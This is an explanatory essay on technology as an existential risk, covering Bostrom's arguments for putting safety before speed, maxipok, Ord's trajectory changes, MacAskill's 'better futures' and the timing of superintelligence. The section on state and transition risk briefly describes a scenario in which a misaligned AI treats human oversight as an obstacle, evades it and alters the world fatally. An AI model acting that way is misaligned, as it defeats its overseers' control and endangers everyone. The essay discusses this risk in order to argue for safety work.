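# Technological development as a risk to the long-run future, and the case for making AI safe

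## Why technology is treated as a risk to humanity's future

Technology accounts for most of the difference between modern lives and those of hunter-gatherers. Some philosophers and economists think it will also decide whether humanity has a long and good future. They think much depends on when powerful technologies arrive, how fast, and in what order. Many of them conclude that making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe, through research and governance, should be a high priority. Much of this debate's vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford.

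The central concept is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's potential for a good future. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the category to separate such risks from disasters that humanity could recover from. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but would not qualify. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, even if everyone survived its founding. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so it would not be a catastrophe in itself if people's distant descendants no longer belonged to the species *Homo sapiens*.

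Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices affect humanity's very long-run outcome. In *Macrostrategy*, presented at the Bank of England, Bostrom (2016) named existential risk, future technological change and the limits of prediction among the things macrostrategists must consider.

How bad an existential catastrophe would be depends partly on whose good one counts. The impersonal view counts the good of all possible future people, including those who will exist only if we act a certain way. The person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes in the 2013 paper, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He saw a bigger difference between the two wars,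 because only the second ends human history, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. His reasoning reflects the impersonal view, since it counts the good of people who would never be born. On a strict person-affecting view, the second war is worse mainly because it also kills the last 1%.

The two views can also differ on how much speed matters. Bostrom observed in 2002 that if a good future has to include the people now alive, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilization would be a disaster if it came eighty years later, because nearly all of them would be dead. He left open the moral question of whether a good future has to include them.

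### Natural hazards and the record of survival

The argument starts from technology rather than asteroids or volcanoes because humanity's age limits how high the risk from natural dangers could plausibly be. The hazard rate is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how high the natural hazard rate could be. They assumed a constant rate $\mu$, which makes the chance of surviving for $t$ years $e^{-\mu t}$, and took *Homo sapiens* to be at least 200,000 years old.

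At an extinction rate of about 1 in 14,000 per year ($\mu = 6.9 \times 10^{-5}$), $\mu t$ is 13.8, and a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting as long as ours has. The paper treats rates above that as all but ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance is one in ten, which makes the rate doubtful but still plausible. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 per year. Over a century, the three rates give extinction risks of roughly 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

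Humanity's long record of survival might reflect luck that every observer must have had, because nobody could look back on a history in which humanity died out. Bostrom warned in 2002 that if only the lucky planets produce observers, past success is no reason to expect more of it. This problem is called an observation selection effect.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this selection effect changes the limits on the extinction rate. They added to the model the random time at which a species becomes able to study its own past, and recalculated the limits on the condition that this happens before extinction. In the simplest version, the limits changed by less than a factor of two, however slowly such observers tend to appear. This is because, when the extinction rate is high, only species that develop this ability early survive long enough to have it. If species typically die out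 within 1,000 years, the rare ones that learn to date fossils must have learned very early, and they would look back on about 1,000 years of history instead of 200,000.

The limit fails if observers take an almost fixed time to emerge, close to 200,000 years, with virtually no chance of emerging sooner. The paper treats this as implausible, partly because modern behavior appeared at such different times in different regions. Artwork and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but the corresponding change spread through Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) goes further, arguing that unobservable histories do not bias estimates from the historical record at all.

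Other evidence fits the low figures. Even the highest of the usual estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once in six million years. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the field, cites a better objection from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that the 1-in-870,000 figure leaves out how a natural shock might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization. That seems right, but most of the danger would then come from modern conditions, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that these would have to multiply the natural risk by somewhere between 14 and 870 for a natural disease to carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction per year.

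The method gives no comparable limit for human-made hazards, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the odds of nuclear war were, by President Kennedy's estimate, between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious limit on all natural risks together and more than 250 times their tightest one. Kennedy's odds were a personal judgment and the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, so the first comparison is shaky, but the second leaves room for a good deal of error.

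### Nuclear weapons and the urn of inventions

Nuclear weapons are also the main precedent for how suddenly such a danger can appear. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), the first atomic bomb was a thousand times as destructive as earlier weapons, and hydrogen bombs were a thousand times as destructive again. The bombing of Hiroshima came only six years after Albert Einstein's letter of warning to President Roosevelt. Governments had no earlier case to learn from, and trial and error is a poor method when one error could kill hundreds of millions of people.

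Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to control because they require uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are rare and which governments can guard. Engineered pathogens, among other things, might require no such scarce material, according to the brief. It also estimates that all future economic activity is worth more than 2,000 trillion dollars, assuming no further growth and a 3% discount rate. A 10% chance of technological catastrophe, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.1% a year; if the catastrophe destroyed a tenth of that value, the expected loss would be 200 billion dollars a year. The 10% figure comes from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who are not a neutral sample. Still, the estimated loss depends little on distant generations, because a 3% discount rate reduces anything a century away to about a twentieth of its value.

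The nuclear case shows that a technology can raise destructive power a thousandfold within a few years, before anyone has institutions for dealing with it. However, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Climate modelers disagree about how much soot burning cities would put into the upper atmosphere. One team estimates that more than five billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, while another expects much milder effects.

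*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (somewhat harmful, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it has no way of putting a ball back.

Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of the nuclear bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that physics would rule out an easily made bomb. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would have led clever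 people to guess at the reason. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, out of malice or curiosity, and then somebody else would have done the same.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present world order, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing illegal acts, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people have varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts for over a decade.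 This threshold is lower than the one for existential catastrophe.

The easy-bomb story shows that a black ball is conceivable and that humanity's survival with nuclear physics owed something to luck, but it does not establish how likely a black ball is. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question. He says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he does not infer that civilization is doomed. Humanity's survival of a vast number of past inventions does not show that future ones will be safe. A record of survival is reassuring for natural hazards, but that reasoning requires a hazard that stays constant or falls, and the power of inventions has been rising. Bostrom also conceded in 2013 that one possible remedy, a system strong enough to monitor everyone or to censor dangerous knowledge indefinitely, would carry existential risks of its own, such as permanent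 repression.

### Why permanent stagnation also counts as a disaster

Stopping technological development could also be an existential disaster, because the definition of existential risk covers the loss of humanity's potential as well as the loss of human lives. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential disasters includes what he calls "crunches", in which people survive but never develop much further. A society might collapse and be unable to rebuild because the easily mined coal and metals are gone. A world government might use surveillance to stop technological progress for good. Or the remaining steps might prove too hard, which he calls technological arrest.

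In the 2013 paper, Bostrom renames this category permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Maturity here means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. He argues that a civilization that never reaches it forgoes most of the good it could have done and may be stuck on Earth when the brightening sun makes the planet uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. He compares the present to a rocket in midair. The rocket was stable on the launch pad and would be stable in space, but reducing its thrust to hover would only delay a crash.

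Whether a modest, comfortable civilization that lasts a billion years would be a catastrophe depends on how much weight one gives to the larger future it gave up, and someone with a person-affecting view may give that future very little. Stagnation is also an existential disaster only if it is permanent, so a pause of ten or fifty years would not count unless it became irreversible. In 2002 Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than sudden extinction. The argument therefore leaves plenty of room for caution about particular technologies, but it makes the main question how to develop technology rather than whether to develop it.

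In a shorter essay, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom points out that the technologies that create the greatest risks could also reduce others. Biotechnology could produce both new pathogens and better vaccines. The most extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. It might end humanity's control over its own future, but it might also develop defenses that people would never have found.

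### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a reason to doubt that humanity could continue its research and leave out only the dangerous inventions. His technological completion conjecture is that if research does not stop, every important capability that is physically possible will eventually be obtained. On this view, neglecting a line of research only delays the result. As instruments and general understanding improve, the neglected route gets easier until a tiny effort is enough, or somebody reaches the same capability another way.

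The conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to achieve, or people might continue research forever but choose never to build a particular technology. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, and it might stop. Bostrom offers no proof, and calls the conjecture a bold version of an idea that one might find broadly plausible while allowing exceptions. Even if it is true, it gives only weak support to an argument about the coming decades, because a technology that will "eventually" be developed might take ten years or a thousand.

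Even if the conjecture is true, people may not use every capability they gain, and the results may depend on laws, on chance and on which technology comes first. For example, a vaccine is more useful if it exists before the engineered virus it protects against. Differential technological development is the policy of influencing this order by delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom also recommends speaking of technological "development" instead of "progress", because greater capability does not necessarily make things better.

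### State risk and transition risk

Whether it is better for a technology to arrive sooner or later depends on the kind of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition. Transition risk, which Bostrom also calls step risk, arises once, when humanity passes from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, illustrates state risk with asteroids. If humanity cannot deflect them, the chance of an impact by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen.

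The 2006 Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year when it calculated its discount rate. At that rate, the risk of extinction is $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$ over a century and about 63% over a thousand years. A small state risk therefore becomes a large one if nobody removes it, so it is better to remove it early.

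Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, represents transition risk differently, as a single drop in the curve of humanity's chance of survival over time. A one-off risk of 10% multiplies that chance by 0.9. When this is combined with the Stern Review's state risk, the chance of surviving the century is $0.9 \times 0.905 \approx 0.81$, whether the transition comes in year 10 or year 90.

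The date starts to matter if preparation can reduce the transition risk, or if the transition changes the state risk that follows. Suppose both are true, and a successful transition ends the 0.1% yearly hazard. This optimistic assumption is close to what some writers call the time of perils, in which risk is high now but very low for a civilization that gets through. Going ahead in year 10 gives a survival chance of $0.990 \times 0.90 \approx 0.89$. Waiting until year 30 without preparing lowers this to about 0.87. If people spend the extra twenty years on safety work that halves the transition risk to 5%, the chance rises to $0.970 \times 0.95 \approx 0.92$. These numbers are invented, and much of the dispute over AI is about what the real ones are.

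The arrival of superintelligence is the standard example of a transition risk. The concern is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. In the scenario ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe, a highly capable system whose aims differ somewhat from the intended ones treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets around it, and changes the environment in ways people do not survive. The danger might arise only once, around the time such systems first appear.

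A single technology can pose both a transition risk and a state risk. The first atomic test, in 1945, seemed to pose a transition risk because some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because decisions should be judged by the knowledge available at the time. The nuclear arsenals that followed still exist and pose a state risk. AI could also pose both kinds of risk if dangerous systems, or the means of misusing them, remain after the first transition has gone well.

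Five positions on what to do about all this recur in the literature:

- Safety should come before speed, because on the impersonal view even a long delay costs little compared with a small increase in the chance of existential catastrophe.
- Governments and researchers should change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protection against a danger exists before the danger does.
- Faster progress may lower total risk, since it shortens the time humanity spends in dangerous conditions and makes people rich enough to pay for safety.
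- Building superintelligence soon may be worth a considerable risk for people alive today, who will otherwise die of age and disease, as Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues from a person-affecting standpoint.
- States should halt or slow the development of advanced AI until there is good reason to think that people can control it.

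## The case for safety before speed

The argument for putting safety before speed starts from an apparent reason for haste. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how much good humanity forgoes for each year that it fails to settle space. An advanced civilization could use the energy of stars, which now goes unused, to support people living good lives. Delay therefore loses the value of the lives those people would have lived in the meantime.

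His calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, which contains roughly $10^{13}$ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilization might build computers around each star that perform $10^{42}$ operations per second. A human brain performs about $10^{17}$ or fewer, and Bostrom assumes that a computer simulating a brain in enough detail would have a person's experiences. The number of minds that could exist at once is then

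$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}.$$

If a life lasts a century, Bostrom estimates that each century of delay means about $10^{38}$ fewer lives, or about $10^{29}$ fewer per second. For readers who doubt that simulated minds would have experiences, he gives a more cautious estimate that counts only biological humans. If each star supported $10^{10}$ of them, the supercluster would hold $10^{23}$ people, and each second of delay would mean more than $10^{13}$ (ten trillion) fewer lives.

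Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce, so given these numbers, it seems they should put speeding up technology above all else. Settling space even one second sooner would do more good than any ordinary charity could.

### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

The calculation so far leaves out the chance that humanity never settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could change the date of settlement by years or decades. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of humanity's future, far more than the tiny fraction lost to such a delay. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

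The claim follows from a simple expected-value calculation. Suppose that a spacefaring civilization would produce the same value $v$ every year until a fixed date $T$ years from now, and that humanity's chance of becoming one is $P$. The expected value of the future is $PvT$. If people raise the chance by $\Delta P$ at the price of a delay of $d$ years, the expected value becomes $(P + \Delta P)\,v\,(T - d)$. The two are equal when

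$$d = \frac{\Delta P}{P + \Delta P}\,T.$$

If $T$ is a billion years and $\Delta P$ is 0.01, the break-even delay is 10 million years (1% of $T$) when the extra percentage point makes success certain. When it raises the chance of success from 80% to 81%, the break-even delay is a little over 12 million years, because a delay loses less expected value when success is less likely.

The yearly value $v$ has dropped out of the formula, so the choice between safety and speed depends on how long the future lasts, not on whether the supercluster could hold $10^{38}$ simulated minds or $10^{23}$ biological people. This makes the argument sturdier than its more exotic numbers make it seem. Even if humanity lasted only a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, one percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of about 10,000 years.

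In his 2013 paper, Bostrom adds two reasons why delay may do little harm. Since nothing travels faster than light, a civilization would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. It might also do best to save most of its energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computations would be more efficient. He therefore calls a delay of several million years "brief".

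The calculation shows that delay directly loses very little value, but it doesn't show that slowing down is safer, because delay could still lower $P$. At the Stern Review's assumed extinction risk of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would add about one percentage point of risk, which would cancel a one-point gain from better preparation.

### What the argument assumes

The argument requires that value add up across people, so that a good life counts just as much however many other people have one. It also requires that a life's value not depend on when someone lives it, and that future lives be worth living. Finally, it depends on the impersonal view, because speed matters much more on a person-affecting view.

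Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that future lives will be worth living, because a civilization able to settle the supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. However, such a civilization might not do so. His 2013 paper describes a future in which machines without consciousness replace people, leaving nobody to enjoy the wealth.

Several of the assumptions can be weaker than a strict utilitarian's. Welfare might include friendship, noble character and the appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure. Value might also not simply add up across lives. For example, part of the good might lie in diversity, which grows more slowly as the population rises. The conclusion still holds if some other significant part keeps growing with the number of good lives. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that a much broader set of moral views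 than Bostrom's supports a similar priority for the long-run future.

Bostrom also writes that the argument can accommodate "some degree" of discounting, but there is not much room for it. Suppose that we discount future welfare at a constant rate $\rho$ per year. A delay of $d$ years then multiplies the value of the whole future by $e^{-\rho d}$, and raising the chance of success from 80% to 81% multiplies it by 1.0125. The break-even delay is

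$$d = \frac{\ln 1.0125}{\rho}.$$

At a discount rate of 1% a year, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of about fifteen months instead of 12 million years. Someone who applied that rate should refuse a ten-year delay that raised the chance of success from 80% to 81%, because $0.81 \times e^{-0.1} \approx 0.73$, which is less than 0.80. The delay would have to raise the chance above 88% to be worthwhile. At 0.1% a year, one percentage point is worth a delay of about twelve years, so even a rate that seems negligible makes the case for delay close rather than overwhelming.

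The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, considers whether economists' reasons for discounting apply to welfare. Money received later is worth less partly because people could have invested it in the meantime, and partly because later recipients will probably be richer. Those are good reasons to discount money, but they don't apply to welfare itself. People may prefer to have their own treats sooner, but experiments suggest that they care little about when others receive benefits. Most moral philosophers reject discounting welfare merely because it comes later. Doing so has consequences that are hard to accept, since at 1% a year, one life today would count for as much as about 22,000 lives a thousand years from now.

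Risk is a better reason to give the future less weight, since distant benefits are worth nothing if humanity dies out before they arrive. A yearly risk of extinction that never fell would have the same mathematical effect as a discount rate, and the philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the argument on these grounds.

### Maxipok

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be utilitarians' "priority number one, two, three and four". Ten years later, he expressed the idea as a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

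Under maxipok, safety ranks above every other good cause as well as above speed, and the size of the future does matter for that broader ranking. Bostrom begins with a low estimate that leaves out space and simulated minds. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, the future could hold $10^{16}$ lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, would then save $10^{8}$ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a program certain to save a million. This calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous value, and Bostrom concedes that extremely small probabilities raise unsolved problems.

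He also calls the rule "at best" a rule of thumb, meant to help people set priorities when they act out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. People have other moral aims besides preventing catastrophe. An existential catastrophe could even be good if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

Maxipok also differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Because some chance of extinction always remains, anyone who followed maximin would act as though extinction were coming. Bostrom remarks that, under this rule, we should all start partying.

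### Changes that fall short of catastrophe

Maxipok makes sense only if avoiding catastrophe is by far the best way to improve the distant future. Beckstead accepts most of Bostrom's reasoning in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), but argues that this claim does not follow from it.

He agrees that safety matters more than speed. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion years. That makes humanity's expected future at least 10 billion years long. Lowering existential risk by one in a million therefore adds 10,000 expected years, whereas people could speed up progress by a few decades at most.

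A 1% risk of catastrophe matters because it lowers the expected value of the whole future by 1%, and other things could do the same. If one generation taught the next slightly worse moral values, and the difference persisted, the whole future might be slightly worse. Beckstead calls a lasting shift like this a trajectory change, meaning a change in the path along which wealth, technology, culture and happiness develop. Thomas Edison mostly sped up progress along the existing path, since somebody else would have invented the light bulb. The drafting of the United States Constitution changed the path, because a different group of men could easily have written a different document, and amending it is now difficult.

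Preventing extinction would be a much bigger trajectory change than improving a constitution, but it might also be much harder. Beckstead saw no clear reason to expect bigger changes to be the better use of effort. He still thought reducing existential risk was potentially the most attractive option, partly because it doesn't require predicting the distant future in any detail. He counted preventing a catastrophe as a trajectory change, but some later writing, such as *Past and future trajectory changes* on the EA Forum, uses the term only for other ways of improving the future.

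Ord gives these ideas a mathematical form. Let $v(t)$ be the value that humanity produces per year at time $t$, with $t = 0$ as the present and $\tau$ as the end of humanity's future. The total value of the future is the area under the curve,

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt = \bar{v}\,\tau,$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average value per year. The method suits any moral view on which we can assign value to particular times and add it up. It does not suit a view that cares about, say, the average well-being of everyone who will ever live.

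Ord describes four idealized changes. An advancement makes everything happen a fixed time sooner. A speed-up makes all later progress faster by some percentage, such as 1%. A gain adds a fixed amount to the value of every future year, and an enhancement raises that value by a fixed proportion. The table gives the approximate value of each change, and of a better chance of surviving near-term risks. Here $v_0$ is the value per year now and $v_\tau$ is the value per year at the end.

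| Change | Value added if the end date is fixed | Value added if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement by $\delta t$ years | $(v_\tau - v_0)\,\delta t$ | $-v_0\,\delta t$ |
| Speed-up by a factor $\gamma_t$ | $(v_\tau - \bar{v})(1 - 1/\gamma_t)\,\tau$ | $-\bar{v}\,(1 - 1/\gamma_t)\,\tau$ |
| Gain of $\delta v$ per year | $\delta v\,\tau$ | does not apply |
| Enhancement by a factor $\gamma_v$ | $(\gamma_v - 1)\,\bar{v}\,\tau$ | does not apply |
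| Chance of survival raised by a factor $\gamma_p$ | $(\gamma_p - 1)\,\bar{v}\,\tau$ | does not apply |

An advancement skips the next $\delta t$ years at today's level of value. If an external event such as the death of the sun fixes the end date, humanity gains $\delta t$ extra years at the final level. If humanity's own technology causes the end, the advancement may also make the end come sooner, in which case the skipped years are lost.

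The value of an advancement does not grow with $\tau$ in either case, but the value of improving the chance of survival does. This is the mathematical reason that Bostrom's argument favors safety over speed. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% gives $\gamma_p = 81/80 = 1.0125$, which adds 1.25% to the expected value of the future, however long that future is. If humanity would last a million years and spend most of them at a high plateau of value, reaching every stage a year sooner would be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

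Enhancements follow the same formula as survival, so an enhancement of 1.25% would be worth as much as that extra percentage point. But genuine enhancements are hard to find, because they have to be improvements that would never have happened otherwise, and most improvements would have come eventually. At least five parts of the world developed farming independently, so whoever did it first probably only made it happen sooner. Extinction clearly makes a lasting difference because nobody can undo it. Ord thinks better values could make one too, if people improved them shortly before something made humanity's values permanent.

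### Improving a future that survives

How much enhancements matter depends on how far a surviving future would fall short of the best one. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series from the research organization Forethought, thinks it would fall very far short. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement to the series, write the expected value of the future as approximately

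$$S \times F,$$

where $S$ ("surviving") is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and $F$ ("flourishing") is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. They measure $F$ as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill illustrates this with $S = 0.8$ and $F = 0.1$, which are close to his own views. Eliminating all existential risk would raise the product from 0.08 to 0.10, a gain of 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it from 0.08 to 0.80, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising $F$ from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating existential risk.

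The factor of 36 depends heavily on the inputs, and no measurement supports any particular value of $F$. MacAskill and Trammell think values from $S = 0.65$ and $F = 0.5$ to $S = 0.99$ and $F = 0.01$ are reasonable, which gives a factor between 1.9 and 9,801.

Some of the disagreement with Bostrom is also about definitions. His 2013 paper counts a technologically mature future as an existential catastrophe if it can never achieve more than a small part of its potential value. Ord suggests that a future could keep up to about a tenth of its potential value and still count as a catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as surviving if it is worth more than a thousandth of the best one. A future permanently stuck at 5% would therefore be a catastrophe for Bostrom but a disappointing case of survival for MacAskill and Trammell. They would describe improving it as increasing flourishing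 rather than reducing existential risk.

Disagreement remains about smaller losses. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine that terrorists could soon use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, governments should create it. But if a future in which humanity survives without the world government is worth 1, creating it lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

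One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum post about the paper, replied that maxipok may still be a valuable heuristic even if the strong form the paper attacks is false. Calling it a heuristic fits what Bostrom wrote in 2013, and one invented case does little to weaken a rule of thumb. Such cases would undermine the rule if they were common, which depends on whether likely futures fall into two groups, one nearly worthless and the other nearly ideal. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if they do. He suggested that many civilizations, once they are good enough, might approach the best path over time.

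MacAskill and Assadi doubt Bostrom's suggestion. An immortal dictator might never find out what is morally best, or might not care. Different groups might also divide up space, with some using their share well and others wasting theirs, so the total value could fall anywhere between worthless and ideal. The second possibility is more damaging to Bostrom's suggestion because it requires only that groups keep disagreeing.

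Another defense of the two-group picture is that value has an upper limit, which any happy and peaceful civilization would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi answer that suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit. If it has none, some bad futures could be far worse than others, and making a terrible one less terrible could matter a great deal.

It is much less clear what people could do today to improve $F$. MacAskill suggests preventing small groups from using AI to concentrate power, giving advanced AI good values as well as making it controllable, and deciding carefully who may claim resources in space. He thinks the strongest objection to his view is doubt about whether such work can succeed. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival but also 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on, so the two factors roughly cancel. Since they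 think the problem of flourishing is about 100 times as large, their figures, taken literally, would make it a far higher priority than survival. They conclude only that its priority is at least comparable, which suggests that they put little weight on these guesses.

The case also depends on today's improvements lasting. MacAskill and Assadi think that some values or institutions could become permanent this century, and that this is at least as likely as extinction. An AI system tasked with enforcing a constitution could keep exact copies of itself and compare them, so its goals might never drift. Star systems may also be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first division of space might never change. Both mechanisms are speculative and depend on technology that does not exist yet.

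If such a moment is coming, time to prepare for it is valuable in the same way as time to prepare against extinction. In a future lasting a billion years, a ten-year postponement would be worthwhile if it improved the expected outcome by one part in a hundred million. A postponement that left worse people in charge could do harm on the same scale. MacAskill and Assadi list international agreements to delay advanced AI as a possible measure, arguing that they would give humanity more time to deliberate.

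## The case for changing the order in which technologies arrive

Preparing for a danger takes time, but people can sometimes prepare without slowing technology as a whole, by trying to finish protective inventions before the dangerous ones arrive. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name differential technological development, largely because he expected some people to develop dangerous technologies despite bans.

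Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban that some people break may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does only a little harm, but not for a technology that could end civilization the first time someone breaks the ban. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this too dismissive, since the locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. But Bostrom's positive claim is compatible with bans being useful, because it requires only that governments and funders can influence how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps which comes first.

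Bostrom's main example was molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building machines atom by atom. He feared microscopic robots that could copy themselves and consume the biosphere. Such a robot looked considerably easier to design than a worldwide defense against it, so the weapon would probably exist for some time before the defense did. He wanted defenses in place before many independent groups could get the weapon, because a technology is extremely hard to contain once many people have it.

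In biotechnology, he recommended speeding up work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying the development and spread of biological weapons as much as possible. He also described a recent accident in which Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The vaccine existed before the virus, so the order was right, but the vaccine wasn't good enough.

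Scientists often object that if one country does not develop a feasible technology, another will. Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that they almost never use this argument to suggest that their own government should cut their funding. The objection fails even if the technological completion conjecture is true, because funding can still affect when a capability arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then.

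### Should superintelligence come first?

Superintelligence was one of the technologies Bostrom wanted to speed up in 2002. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. It could advise on policy and help people build defenses against nanotechnology faster, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The one exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, which might be a better route to superintelligence than AI.

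In the 2014 book he extends the argument to synthetic biology and other dangerous technologies. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and nanotechnology a 5% risk, and that a superintelligence that turns out well would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is

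$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 = 14.5\%.$$

The argument works even if superintelligence is the most dangerous technology of all, because humanity faces its risk in either order.

However, this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If a later arrival reduced its risk from 10% to less than about 5.3%, nanotechnology should come first. By 2014 Bostrom thought there were strong reasons to expect the risk to fall over several decades. Researchers had only recently recognized the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and most of their best ideas were no more than about ten years old. International cooperation and humanity's good sense might also improve. He therefore came to favor a later arrival on the impersonal view, unless the other risks turned out to be very large.

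Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders whether opinions simply follow whichever danger people discuss most, which was more often nanotechnology in 2002 and is now AI. He also points out that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. Still, he finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence for defense will be essential, a possibility he calls unsettling.

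### When delay lowers total risk

Both of Bostrom's positions fit into one calculation. Let $h$ be the yearly hazard from all other technologies until superintelligence arrives, and let $a(T)$ be the risk from superintelligence itself if it arrives in year $T$. If a successful superintelligence ends the other dangers, the total risk is

$$R(T) = 1 - (1 - h)^T\,(1 - a(T)).$$

The table shows three invented cases in which the other technologies pose a risk of 0.1% a year.

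| Superintelligence arrives after | Its own risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10% | 11.8% |
| 50 years | 8% | 12.5% |
| 50 years | 5% | 9.6% |

Waiting the extra thirty years makes superintelligence safer in both of the later cases, but it lowers total risk only if superintelligence's own risk falls below about 7.3%. In general, another year of delay helps if it reduces $a$ by more than about $h(1-a)$, which is 0.09 percentage points at the start of this example.

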